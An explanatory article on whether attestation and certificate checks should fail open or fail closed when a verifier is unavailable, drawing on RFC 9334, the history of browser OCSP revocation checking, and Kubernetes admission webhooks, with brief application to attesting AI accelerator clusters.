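# Fail-open or fail-closed: what to do when attestation cannot be verified

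## What does it mean for an attestation check to fail open or fail closed?

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to an outside party what hardware it has and what software it runs. A protected component measures the machine's firmware and configuration, signs the measurements with a key that the rest of the machine cannot read, and sends them off to be checked. A bank can use attestation to refuse transactions with a machine in an unknown state. A company that rents servers in someone else's data centre can use it to check that nobody has altered them. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have regulators use it to check the chips in large AI clusters.

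The check depends on a service to examine the statement, a network to carry it there, and current certificates from the manufacturer, all of which are outside the machine. When one of these is unavailable, the party that wanted the proof has to decide without it. To fail open is to proceed as if the check had passed, and to fail closed is to refuse as if it had failed. The choice may be a single line of configuration, but it determines whether the machine's owner loses working time during an outage or the other party goes without the proof it asked for.

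### One check from start to finish

The standard vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the Internet's technical standards. Its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), better known as RFC 9334, divides the work among three main roles. The attester is the machine that must prove something. The verifier is the service that examines the proof. The relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion, and could be a job scheduler, a server that holds keys, or a regulator. One organisation can fill more than one role.

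For example, an accelerator, a chip built for the heavy arithmetic of AI, might need a key from a key server to decrypt a model before running it. RFC 9334 describes a very similar case, in which a manufacturer's service releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, only to a device that passes attestation. In this example, the accelerator is the attester and the key server is the relying party.

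The verifier first sends a nonce, a number that the accelerator could not have predicted. The accelerator has to sign the nonce together with its measurements, so replaying an earlier response does not work. The signed bundle is called the evidence. An isolated part of the chip takes the measurements, often in layers, with code in read-only memory measuring the bootloader before starting it and the bootloader then measuring the next piece of software. No layer should be able to rewrite its own measurement. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed after the verifier sent the nonce, but not that the measurements are equally recent, since the chip may have stored them at boot. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that stored values still hold.

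Evidence is a list of signed numbers. To judge it, the verifier needs collateral: the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's signing key, the reference measurements that approved firmware should produce, and revocation data, a current record of certificates their issuers have withdrawn. The chip vendor may run the services that supply this collateral, as NVIDIA does for its GPUs. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates, compares the measurements with the reference values, and signs an attestation result, which may be a yes or no or something more detailed. The key server applies its own policy to the result and releases or withholds the key. Under RFC 9334, the key server treats the accelerator as noncompliant by default until it receives a valid result.

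The attestation result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the "passport model", the accelerator gets the result from the verifier, keeps it, and presents it to any relying party that requests it. In the "background-check model", the accelerator gives its evidence to the key server, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. If the verifier goes down, an accelerator that already holds a result can keep presenting it until it expires, but a background check needs a working verifier at the moment of decision.

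### Bad, missing and uncheckable evidence

A key server may withhold a key for quite different reasons. The evidence may be bad, meaning the verifier examined it and found, for example, an invalid signature or firmware with unacceptable vulnerabilities. It may be missing, because the machine sent nothing or too little to judge. Or it may be uncheckable, because the verifier is down or lacks the collateral to judge it. In that case, the machine sent everything the verifier asked for, and the evidence may be good.

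The draft standard *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a numerical code that distinguishes bad evidence from the absence of a finding. For each of eight aspects of a machine, such as its hardware or its configuration, the verifier can report a number between −128 and 127. Each number belongs to one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated and none. Bad evidence falls in the contraindicated tier, where 99, for instance, means that cryptographic validation failed. The "none" tier covers the absence of a finding, with 0 for insufficient evidence, 1 for elements that the verifier cannot evaluate, and −1 for a verifier malfunction.

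The procedure that Voit and colleagues suggest treats bad evidence and a failure to verify the same way when deciding whether to admit a machine. The relying party admits a machine only if every mandatory claim is affirming. A machine whose result is too old gets an empty set of claims, so it is not admitted. That is a reasonable rule for admission, but the records should separate the two cases. Bad evidence is a reason to investigate the machine, while a verifier malfunction gives no information about it. An operator who logs every timeout as a failed attestation won't be able to pick out the few real failures.

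An attestation check can fail open or closed only when the evidence is missing or cannot be checked. If the evidence is bad, the check has worked and the result is refusal.

### Where the chain breaks, and what the relying party sees

Attestation can be interrupted at the machine, the network, the verifier or the collateral service. The machine may have crashed, or its operator may have switched attestation off. The network may drop traffic anywhere along the route. The verifier may be down or overloaded, or it may be running normally but unable to reach the collateral service, so it cannot evaluate the evidence it has received.

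Network faults can be deliberate. Some designs replace nonces with epoch IDs, markers that a central distributor sends out at intervals so that everyone can tell old statements from new ones. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attacker who drops these markers on their way to one machine keeps that machine in a past epoch. Its evidence or results then stay permanently stale, which causes a denial of service against a machine that has not changed.

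Many services may depend on one verifier. An outage there can bring them all down, according to *Verifier Governance* (2025), a guidance paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body for hardware-protected computing. The consortium recommends that a verifier be more available than the applications that rely on it, with several load-balanced copies in separate locations. It leaves the actual level of availability to each customer, so a given verifier may not meet the recommendation.

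These breaks look much alike to the relying party because in each case a timer runs out before a result arrives. The key server in the example can narrow the possibilities a little. In a background check, it has already received evidence from the accelerator, which shows that the machine is up. But the evidence is opaque to the key server, so it cannot determine whether the verifier would have approved it. The key server can also send the verifier a test query. An answer would rule out a general outage, but the collateral for that one type of chip could still be faulty.

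With a passport, the key server has less information. The accelerator arrives with no result or an old one, and any explanation comes from the accelerator or its operator, whose honesty the check was meant to make irrelevant. The key server cannot tell a firewall rule that blocks the verifier's address from a broken router. The −1 code in the draft standard would help when a damaged verifier can still sign a message, but a verifier that has lost its network connection cannot send any code.

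### Checking once or checking repeatedly

The effect of an outage depends on when the relying party asks for an attestation result. If it asks only at admission, the decision to let a machine or workload join a cluster or receive credentials, an outage affects only newcomers. However, a machine that passed at admission can later load different software without anyone noticing. Frequent checks only shorten this gap, because a machine's state can change immediately after it signs its evidence.

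RFC 9334 expresses the limit as an inequality. If the verifier produced a result at time *t*₁ and the relying party wants to act on it at time *t*₂, the result is fresh enough only while

*t*₂ − *t*₁ < *T*

where *T* is a threshold that the relying party sets. The verifier may also write an expiry time into the result. An admission-only check applies this test once. A repeated check goes on applying it, so a running machine needs a new result before each old one runs out, and an outage that lasts longer than the time remaining will catch machines that are already at work.

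Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer, in a protected part of the device, that forces a reboot if fresh attestation results stop arriving. It is meant to defeat malware that holds a device hostage by preventing it from restarting. A long verifier outage would also stop the results, so healthy devices would reboot too.

### Three defaults

With both kinds of check in view, the possible defaults are these:

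| Default | A new machine asks for admission | A running machine is due for a new check |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | Admit it | Let it run |
| Fail-closed | Refuse it | Stop it or withdraw its credentials |
| Fail-static | Refuse it | Let it run |

Browser engineers call fail-open "soft-fail" and fail-closed "hard-fail", terms they use for when a browser cannot find out whether an issuer has revoked a website's certificate. A third policy, fail-static, keeps machines that are already running and admits no new ones. If machines are checked only at admission, fail-static is identical to fail-closed. The two differ when running machines are rechecked, because fail-static lets them keep running even if the check cannot be completed. It therefore needs a time limit, without which it is fail-open for every machine admitted before the outage.

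Real systems also have options between failing open and failing closed. RFC 9334 mentions reducing access or privileges for systems that cannot be verified, as well as taking them out of service.

What counts as refusal depends on the action the check guards. The Coder Cafe's *Fail Open Fail Closed* gives the example of a service that decides whether machines may reboot, and that rejects the request when a critical dependency is unavailable. A missing answer there keeps the machine running, whereas in the watchdog design it restarts the machine. Both designs fail closed, but the first is meant to prevent an unwise reboot and the second to prevent malware from keeping control of the machine.

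### Safe for whom?

Much of the older literature uses the term "fail-safe", which is confusing. Makers of electric door locks call a lock "fail-safe" if it unlocks when the power fails and "fail-secure" if it stays locked. iDigHardware's *FAQs About Fail Safe and Fail Secure* (2022) explains that a fail-safe lock on an exterior door lets anyone into the building during a power cut. Fail-secure hardware is therefore much more common where the lock controls entry and does not affect exit.

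An unlocked door is often the right choice for saving lives, but electric strikes (the powered catches in a door frame) on fire doors must be fail-secure so that the door stays latched during a fire, according to iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012). Firefighters can still get through without power, using a tool or a key or credential from a key box, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020). The safe state of a lock therefore depends on whether the designer is thinking of a trapped occupant, a thief or a spreading fire. Lock designers avoid much of the conflict by treating exit and entry separately. Fail-static similarly treats machines inside a cluster differently from those outside it.

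*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) lists both meanings of "fail-safe" and calls them opposing design alternatives. In one sense, a synonym for "fail-secure", the system preserves its secure state, though something else may be damaged as a result. In the other, the system prevents damage to specified data, property or life, though its security may be breached as a result. The glossary advises that Internet standards documents not use the word without defining it. It has no entry matching fail-static; the nearest is "fail-soft", the selective shutdown of non-essential functions.

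The best-known argument for failing closed is the principle of "fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles for protecting shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They credit it to E. Glaser in 1965. The word "safe" is ambiguous, but here it means that a system should deny access by default and list the conditions that permit it, rather than allow access by default and list the grounds for refusal.

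Their reason is that some mistakes are easier to notice than others. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing access, which people soon notice, while one that excludes people tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The same reasoning applies well to attestation. Engineers notice when a fail-closed verifier goes down because jobs stop, but when a fail-open verifier goes down, the cluster looks normal unless someone has set up an alarm.

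The argument is a weaker guide for machines that are already running. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a related case, in which an owner revokes a user's access to a file while the user is working with it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may severely disrupt the work. They do not settle the matter by appealing to the default. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their paper, also sets out the principle of "complete mediation", which requires a check on every access and calls for scepticism towards any scheme that saves time by reusing an earlier result. That scepticism applies to letting a machine keep running on its last good attestation.

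The principle also does not address someone who breaks the check on purpose. The same paper lists unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, along with unauthorised release and modification of information, and adds that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. Anyone who can interrupt a fail-closed verifier can cause such a denial for every machine that depends on it. If the verifier fails open, the same interruption lets in a machine that has not been checked.

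## What did browsers learn from accepting certificates they could not check?

Browser engineers have faced this choice since the 2000s. When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority (CA) that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. The browser can check the signature on its own, but it needs information from the CA to tell whether the CA has since revoked the certificate, perhaps because someone stole the matching private key. The CA's servers do not always respond.

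For years the major browsers accepted a certificate even when they could not check it. Engineers argued over that default and measured it, then largely replaced the live check with designs that depend less on a server responding in time.

### Revocation lists and the status protocol

CAs publish revocations in two forms. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file listing the serial numbers of certificates a CA has revoked. A browser has to download the whole file to check one certificate. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which dates from 1999, lets the browser check a single certificate by sending its serial number to a server called an OCSP responder. The responder returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", along with the period for which the answer is valid.

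OCSP answers can be days old, because CAs generate them in advance and distribute them through content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies on servers around the world. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, surveyed several popular CAs and found that their answers were valid for about seven days. Industry rules at the time allowed anything from eight hours to ten days. Someone who steals a key can therefore keep presenting an old "good" answer until it expires, even if the CA revoked the certificate on the day of the theft. An attestation result with an expiry time has the same weakness.

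### Why browsers let unchecked certificates through

Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome browser, gave the main reasons for soft-fail in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), on his blog ImperialViolet. Some requests to responders fail because the Internet is unreliable, and a hard-fail browser would show an error page each time. On public Wi-Fi, such as a hotel's, the login page often uses a certificate, but the network blocks all other traffic, including OCSP, until the guest logs in. A hard-fail browser would therefore block the page the guest needs to get online.

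Langley's last reason for failing open was the risk of deliberate attack. If every browser failed closed, anyone who could flood one CA's responder with traffic could take down many websites at once. Attackers would then target the responders, and Langley doubted whether CAs could afford to defend them.

False alarms also weaken security. Sullivan pointed out in *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters*, an article for the network company Cloudflare, that people learn to click through warnings when they see them on good sites.

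The responders were unreliable partly because nobody had depended on them. According to Ristić, Internet Explorer didn't turn OCSP on by default until 2006, and Firefox followed in 2008. Until then, CAs had received almost no OCSP traffic and had invested little in the service. When browsers began sending requests, the requests often failed, and browser vendors chose to ignore the failures.

In *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), Langley tested how browsers behaved when they could not check whether a certificate had been revoked. He wrote a small proxy that let secure connections through but returned an error to every other request, including every revocation check. Internet Explorer 8 showed no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 only dropped the special marking for a higher grade of certificate, which Langley did not notice until a reader told him. Chrome 12 on Windows displayed a small warning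 that he expected most people to ignore.

### An attacker who can use the certificate can block the check

In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A stolen certificate is useful only to someone who can intercept traffic between a user and the real website, such as someone who runs a fake Wi-Fi access point, works at an Internet provider, or controls the cables into a country. An attacker in any of these positions can also intercept traffic between the user and the CA. If the attacker drops the OCSP request, the browser receives no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

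The check may work 99% of the time, but only when nobody is attacking. Making the responders more reliable doesn't help, because an attacker can still make the check fail.

The argument depends on where the attacker is. An attacker close to the website's servers can impersonate the site to everyone but usually can't interfere with traffic between distant users and the CA, so those users would still be told that the certificate is revoked. In 2011 Langley counted this as a case where revocation works, but by 2014 he had largely withdrawn that concession for two reasons. First, the attacker can attach an old "good" answer to the connection, and the browser will accept that answer until it expires. Second, and more importantly, CAs check who owns a domain by sending an email or looking for a specified page on the site. An attacker who controls the site's traffic can pass that test and obtain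 a new certificate. If the owner gets that certificate revoked, the attacker can go to another CA.

Soft-fail works much better against someone who emails malicious software. Software publishers also sign their programs with certificates, and a computer can check whether the publisher's certificate has been revoked before running the program. The sender can deliver the program without intercepting any traffic, and probably can't intercept the recipient's OCSP request. Langley accepted that soft-fail is worthwhile here because it makes the attack substantially harder. It will also catch people who aren't trying to evade it, such as an administrator who forgot to replace a revoked certificate.

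Anyone evaluating another fail-open check should establish whether an attacker in a position to use a bad credential would also control the path to the checking service. If so, the check stops only accidents and careless opponents.

Langley weighed this small benefit against the measured delay. The median successful OCSP check took about 300 milliseconds and the mean was nearly a second, which implies that a minority took far longer. The checks also revealed to the CA which sites a user was visiting. Chrome stopped making them for most certificates in 2012. It kept them for the higher-grade "extended validation" certificates until version 106, according to text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022). In *Enable online OCSP/CRL checks*, its documentation for Edge, Microsoft also describes the checks as having no significant security benefit, and it leaves them off by default.

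### How often the responders failed

The most thorough measurement of responders is a 2018 study by Chung, Lok and colleagues, *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, which examined whether the web could move to a hard-fail design. They selected up to 50 certificates for each of 536 responders, 14,634 certificates in all, and requested the status of each one every hour from 25 April to 4 September. They sent the requests from Oregon, Virginia, São Paulo, Paris, Sydney and Seoul. They counted a request as successful if the server returned the standard HTTP success code, even if the content was unusable.

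No location got successful replies from all the responders in any hour. Two responders failed every request, and another 29 failed every request from at least one location. Temporary outages affected 36.8% of responders at least once and usually lasted a couple of hours. Chung and colleagues give the overall failure rate as 1.7% of requests, but their averages for single locations run from 2.2% in Virginia to 5.7% in São Paulo. An overall average can't be lower than all the location averages, so it is safer to say that a few per cent of requests failed.

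That number overstates the failures an ordinary user would have met, because it gives tiny responders the same weight as huge ones. Chung and colleagues also examined about 60 hours of logs from Akamai, a large CDN. Its servers contacted only about 20 responders, and every contact succeeded.

Large responders did sometimes fail, however. On 25 April 2018 the responder of the CA Comodo was unreachable from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul for two hours. Another 14 responders failed at the same time because their names or addresses led to the same Comodo servers. Nobody in those three places could check the certificate status of about 163,000 of the million most popular websites. If browsers had made a fresh query for each connection and failed closed, users there could not have opened those sites.

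Chung and colleagues still did not regard responder availability as a barrier to failing closed. The outages in their data lasted hours, while the median OCSP response was valid for a week, so anyone who fetched responses early and kept them would have got through nearly all of the outages. Speed was no longer much of an obstacle either. They cite a median delay of 291 milliseconds in a 2012 study and 20 milliseconds in a 2016 study, by which time CDNs were handling 94% of requests.

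Soft-fail probably kept some responders unreliable. *Google's Certificate Revocation Server Is Down* (agwa.name, 2018) recounts that Google's own responder was down for about two days in January 2018. Chrome users could not have noticed, and other mainstream browsers ignored the failure. The person who reported it on a Mozilla mailing list had set his browser to hard-fail and could not open any Google site. Sullivan wrote at Cloudflare that some CAs had outages lasting several days without any effect on the sites that used their certificates, so CAs got little feedback when a responder broke. Saltzer and Schroeder's point about unnoticed failures applies to the service as well as to the check. An attestation verifier is likely to decay in the same way if nobody notices when it is down.

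### Apple's slow server

On 12 November 2020, Mac users around the world could not open applications. When an application starts, a macOS background process called trustd sends an OCSP request to check whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. The check was soft-fail, so if there was no Internet connection, trustd gave up and the application opened normally.

*Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) gathers accounts of the hang, which Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, traced to trustd. He found that blocking trustd's connection to Apple's server fixed the problem, as did disconnecting from the Internet. Jacopo Jannone explained that the server had become extremely slow but was still reachable, so the condition for giving up was never met. Daring Fireball (2020), a blog about Apple, called it an embarrassing bug in a design that handled a missing network but not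 an unresponsive server.

In its incident report, Apple (2020) said the problem lasted from 11:54 to 13:43 Pacific time and estimated that it affected about 60% of traffic. The responder was healthy, but the CDN in front of it was faulty. Apple's certificate team received no alert for 52 minutes because its monitoring did not cover every region. Apple later added outside CDNs and widened the monitoring. It also told reporters that a separate configuration error had kept Macs from storing OCSP responses, which would have made them more dependent on the server. Johnson later observed that the storage period seemed to have increased from five minutes to half a day.

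A policy for checks that cannot be completed must define when to stop waiting for one. Software can detect a refused connection at once, but if a server accepts the connection and never responds, only a timeout ends the wait. Until then, a soft-fail check blocks the user just as a hard-fail check would. A scheduler that attests 200 machines one after another, with a 30-second timeout for each, would take 100 minutes to get through the list with an unresponsive verifier, even if its policy is to admit them all. text/plain describes a milder version of this problem on office networks, where a firewall that silently drops OCSP traffic made Chromium's connections very slow.

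Shortening the timeout makes fail-open easier to attack, because an attacker only has to delay the answer briefly instead of blocking it. Under fail-closed, a short timeout can cause wrongful refusals but never admits an unchecked machine. In either case, it helps to fetch answers in advance and to remember that a server has just failed, so that each new request does not repeat the wait.

A few weeks before the outage, Apple had accidentally revoked one of HP's certificates, and HP's printer software stopped working on many Macs. The check had worked, but the data were wrong. The service's own mistakes do more harm when people cannot bypass the check, which is a reason to plan for faulty as well as missing collateral.

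### Letting the website bring the proof

With OCSP stapling, which became a standard in 2006, the website fetches the OCSP answer and sends it with its certificate. This is the web's equivalent of the passport model in RFC 9334, with the website in the attester's role. The browser doesn't need to query the CA live, so the CA learns nothing about the user, and a Wi-Fi login page can staple its own answer.

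If the responder goes down, a well-run site keeps presenting its last answer until that answer expires. Cloudflare built such a system around 2017. A central service fetched answers for every certificate the company managed, renewed each one before it expired, and queued failed requests for retry. Most answers lasted about seven days, which left plenty of time for retries. Sullivan reported valid answers on more than 99.9% of connections.

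Stapling alone doesn't stop an attacker, who can leave the answer out because a soft-fail browser will accept the certificate without it. In 2015 engineers therefore standardised Must-Staple, a marker in the certificate that requires the browser to refuse the connection unless a valid answer comes with the certificate. The website's owner chooses fail-closed for that site and takes on the work of keeping the answer current. A responder outage then harms the site only if it outlasts the stored answer, or if the site has a new certificate and hasn't yet obtained its first answer.

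Must-Staple failed because too few of the other parties supported it. Chung and colleagues found the marker in 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates. They set up a test site whose certificate required a staple, switched stapling off, and visited the site with the main browsers. Only the desktop and Android versions of Firefox refused to connect. The others accepted the certificate without sending their own OCSP request.

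Web servers were not ready either. When Apache could not reach the responder, it threw away its stored answer even if that answer was still valid. With Must-Staple, a brief fault at the CA could therefore have taken the website down immediately. Nginx kept the old answer but sent none to the first visitor after a restart or a new certificate. In *Feature request*, a discussion among Chromium developers and users, one developer wrote that the team's experience and user metrics showed the idea wasn't ready, though it was not fundamentally flawed.

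Let's Encrypt, the CA that had issued 97% of the Must-Staple certificates in Chung and colleagues' count, began rejecting all requests for them on 7 May 2025. Aas (2024) announced the decision in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* and attributed it to the lack of browser support and to stapling software that created serious risks of downtime.

### Sending the list to the browser in advance

In 2012, Google began collecting revocations it considered important into a list called a CRLSet and sending it to browsers through Chrome's update system. The browser checks certificates against its own copy. If the update service goes down, every website still works, and the browser misses only the revocations made since its last update.

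A pushed list is also harder to block than a live check. An attacker can defeat a live check by blocking it only during the attack. To defeat a pushed list, Langley explained, the attacker must keep the victim from receiving any update from the moment of revocation until the attack. Someone running a fake access point in a café can't do that, but a government that controls the victim's connection for weeks might. Langley accepted this limit because such a government could also block the browser's security updates.

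CRLSets left out most revocations to save space. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that they covered about 35,000 of four million revocations, or 1%. Google had hoped to include the revocations that signalled a security problem and skip the routine ones, but there is no reliable way to tell them apart because about half of all revocations come with no stated reason.

Mozilla's CRLite encodes all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs into a compact filter. The raw CRLs disclosed to Mozilla's root programme total about 300 MB, but with CRLite each user downloads an average of 300 kB a day, through a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between. Firefox fetches an update every 12 hours and checks the filter on each new connection.

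The change also saved time. A Mozilla engineer had written on the blog Insufficient Coffee (2020) that an OCSP check took about 130 milliseconds on a first connection. As CRLite's share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, Firefox's median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to stop using OCSP for ordinary domain-validated certificates in version 142. It has since extended CRLite to Firefox for Android. In 2026 the data began to reach software other than browsers, when Ubuntu released an experimental preview that connects the CRLite filter to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

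### The end of OCSP at Let's Encrypt

Once browsers had their own lists, CAs had less reason to run responders. In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to make OCSP optional and CRLs mandatory. Let's Encrypt switched off its responders on 6 August 2025. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) gave privacy as the main reason, since each request told the CA which site someone at a particular IP address was visiting. He added that the service had used considerable resources every year.

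At its peak in 2025, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. The CDN received more than 140,000 requests a second and passed 15,000 of them to Let's Encrypt's own servers. Ristić judged that this work was making nobody safer, because browsers either skipped the check or ignored it when it failed.

OCSP is still used in some specialised places, including NVIDIA's service for GPU certificates. Ristić expected it to last longest in private environments, where one party controls both ends of the connection and can enforce the check. Chrome still has a setting for such cases. According to a configuration guide from the security company Tenable, an administrator can make Chrome hard-fail for certificates from an organisation's own CA. The guide recommends doing so, but warns that users will lose access to sites that use those certificates if the OCSP server goes down.

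### Certificates that last days

In 2011, Langley had proposed a simpler remedy than revocation, which was to issue certificates that are valid for only a few days. To withdraw a certificate, the CA would stop renewing it. A six-hour CA outage would then cause no harm, though one lasting days still would.

On 15 January 2026, Let's Encrypt made such certificates generally available, with a lifetime of 160 hours, a little under seven days. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that website owners have to ask for them and that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default. Let's Encrypt does plan to cut its default lifetime from 90 days to 45 over the next few years. Helme (2026), a security researcher, notes that an industry-wide maximum of 47 days takes effect by 2029. Google's CA already issues certificates that last a single day.

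These certificates change what an attacker gains by blocking access to the CA. Under soft-fail OCSP, a thief with a stolen key can keep using a revoked certificate if browsers can't reach the CA. Blocking the CA doesn't help the thief when the certificate has to be renewed, because it expires without renewal. But somebody who wants to take a website down could now try to keep it from renewing, and an accident at the CA can have the same effect.

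Such an accident happened within four months, on 8 May 2026, when Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates after discovering that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a required field. Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026), a copy of the status messages, shows that issuance stopped at 18:37 UTC and restarted at 21:03. Revocation and CRL publication kept working for the affected certificates, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). Websites with valid certificates were unaffected, as mysites.guru (2026) pointed out, but requests for new certificates and renewals failed.

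Two and a half hours was well within the margin even for the shortest certificates. Ristić (2026), in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, calculated that a six-day certificate comes up for renewal after about four days, leaving some 64 hours before it expires. A site that tries once a day would get about three chances to renew, compared with about thirty for a 90-day certificate renewed a month early. He thought that operators would need staff on weekend shifts. He also noted that a visitor whose clock is wrong may reject a valid certificate, a problem that shorter lifetimes make worse.

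### What carries over to attestation

Langley's argument is stronger when the operator wants to hide something. The operator of an AI cluster controls the machines, the building and the network all the time, whereas someone with a fake Wi-Fi access point controls only the victim's network for an hour. If a regulator's check fails open, the operator can run altered software and block the evidence whenever it would reveal the change.

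The route of the check affects how much the operator can block. In a background check, the relying party reaches the verifier over its own connection, which the operator may be unable to interrupt. The operator resembles Langley's attacker near the website, who could not stop distant users from receiving the CA's "revoked" response. But the operator can still withhold evidence. A relying party that fails open when the verifier is down but refuses when evidence is missing would block the operator's easiest way to avoid the check, though it would remain exposed to anyone able to attack the verifier.

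Some of the reasons for soft-fail hardly apply in a data centre. There are no hotel login pages between a cluster and its verifier, and no members of the public who might learn to ignore warnings. The machines are known in advance, and one organisation often runs both ends. Ristić thought a strict OCSP check could still work in private conditions like these. Other reasons still apply, especially the risk that one failed or flooded service stops everything that depends on it. A website owner can also switch to another CA when theirs is down, but an accelerator has no alternative if only its manufacturer can vouch for its signing key.

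The web's remedies partly apply to attestation. A verifier can store collateral ahead of time, much as Firefox stores its CRLite filter, so that it can keep working during a vendor outage. This works for information the vendor already has, but a list sent in advance cannot show what software a machine is running now. Results that expire quickly help with this, although choosing how long they should last is a separate problem.

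Stapling and short-lived certificates also depend on what the certificate holder wants. A website's owner wants browsers to reject a thief's copy of its certificate, and wants its own proof to stay valid because an expired certificate quickly drives visitors away. A company that rents out attested servers has a similar incentive, since customers may withhold their work or their keys if the proof stops. But a monitored operator may itself be the adversary, and may welcome an outage that prevents verification. The expiry of its attestation result hurts it only if someone else controls something it needs. An accelerator in the operator's own building can go on computing unless its keys, its network access or its own hardware depends on the next result.

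## What do data centres do when the admission check is down?

The operator of a data centre usually owns the machines and runs the service that checks them. It has no reason to deceive its own checker, so a common worry is that a fault in the checker will stop healthy machines. Some of the clearest published defaults apply to the software a cluster runs rather than to the machines, but in both cases the operator has to decide whether to admit something it can't check.

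### The failurePolicy setting in Kubernetes

Many data centres manage their workloads with Kubernetes, open-source software that decides which machine runs which program. Each program is packaged with the files it needs in a container image, and Kubernetes runs it in a Pod, its smallest unit of work. Every request to create, change or delete a Pod goes through a central component, the API server. Before carrying out a request, the API server can send it to a separate service, called an admission webhook, for a decision. A mutating webhook can change the request, for instance to add a missing security setting, and a validating webhook then accepts or rejects it.

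Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes a field called failurePolicy, which the administrator sets for each webhook. If the webhook returns an error or times out, the API server lets the request proceed under "Ignore" and rejects it under "Fail", which is the default. The API server waits 10 seconds for an answer unless the administrator sets another limit between 1 and 30 seconds, so a slow webhook can't cause an open-ended wait like the one Mac users had in 2020.

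The API server also counts rejections by cause. It labels a rejection "no_error" if the webhook turned the request down, and "calling_webhook_error" if the webhook itself failed. An operator can therefore tell a failing webhook from a run of bad requests. Voit and colleagues' draft makes the same distinction for attestation results.

The argument for Fail, according to Kubernetes' *Secure your admission controllers and webhooks* (2022), is that it stops an attacker from bypassing a webhook by disabling it. Because failing closed can also disrupt the cluster, the guidance suggests that critical controls fail closed and less critical ones fail open.

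Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* applies a similar idea to mutating webhooks, advising administrators to let them fail open and to put a validating check after them. If the mutating webhook is down, requests that already comply still go through, and the validating check rejects those that needed correcting. Failing open adds little risk in this arrangement, as long as the validating check is working. The guidance also recommends writing simple rules as expressions that the API server evaluates itself, so that those rules don't depend on an outside service.

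Gatekeeper, a policy webhook for Kubernetes, fails open by default. According to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, its failure policy is set to Ignore, so when the webhook is down "constraints will not be enforced". Gatekeeper relies on a later audit to find whatever got in.

Failing closed can cause a deadlock. Suppose an administrator deletes every node, or machine, in a cluster, including the ones that run Gatekeeper. Adding a new node requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper can't run until there is a node. The administrator has to end the deadlock by deleting Gatekeeper's webhook configuration. This is always possible because Kubernetes doesn't submit changes to webhook configurations to the webhooks themselves.

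iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay* describes an outage of this kind at a company called Jetstack. An automatic repair recycled the nodes running the servers behind one of the company's webhooks. The webhook was set to Fail and covered a broad range of requests, so the API server rejected every write to the cluster, including those needed for recovery.

An attestation verifier could get stuck in the same way if it runs on machines it has to approve. After a power cut, no machine could join without the verifier, and the verifier would have no machine to run on. Kubernetes' remedy is to exempt the part of the cluster where the webhook runs. A similar exemption for a verifier would leave its own machines unchecked, so it is safer to run the verifier on separate machines that something else attests.

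### Why Google admits unchecked images

Kubernetes also has a built-in controller, ImagePolicyWebhook, that sends the names of container images to a policy service for approval. It is off by default. When it is on, a setting called defaultAllow determines what happens if the policy service fails. Kubernetes's sample configuration sets it to "true", which admits the image, so anyone who copies the sample gets a fail-open check. The accompanying text gives no default for a file that omits the setting. The sample also has the API server cache each approval for 50 seconds, so a very short outage might not affect a recently approved image.

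Kubernetes' *imagepolicy* (2025), the documentation for the controller's source code, describes a "failed-open" mark that appears in the audit record when the API server could not reach the policy service. Auditors can use these marks to find unchecked images.

Google sells a similar service called Binary Authorization, which allows only approved images to run on a cluster. It looks up an image's signed approvals by its digest, a hash of its contents. Google calls these approvals attestations, though they concern a software package rather than a machine.

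The admission check in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's hosted version of Kubernetes, fails open. If GKE can't reach the Binary Authorization server, or the server returns an error, GKE admits the image and logs the reason, according to Google Cloud's *Deploy containers (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*. Google attributes this to "a tradeoff between reliability and security".

Its argument is that GKE requests a check whenever a Pod is created or updated, even when Kubernetes is only replacing a dead Pod, so if GKE failed closed, an outage of Binary Authorization would block those replacements. The remaining Pods would have to take on the dead Pods' traffic and might become overloaded too. For example, if ten Pods each run at 80% of capacity and two die, the other eight run at 100%. If one more dies, the remaining seven would need to run at 114%. An outage of Binary Authorization could therefore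 take down the whole cluster even if nobody had deployed anything new.

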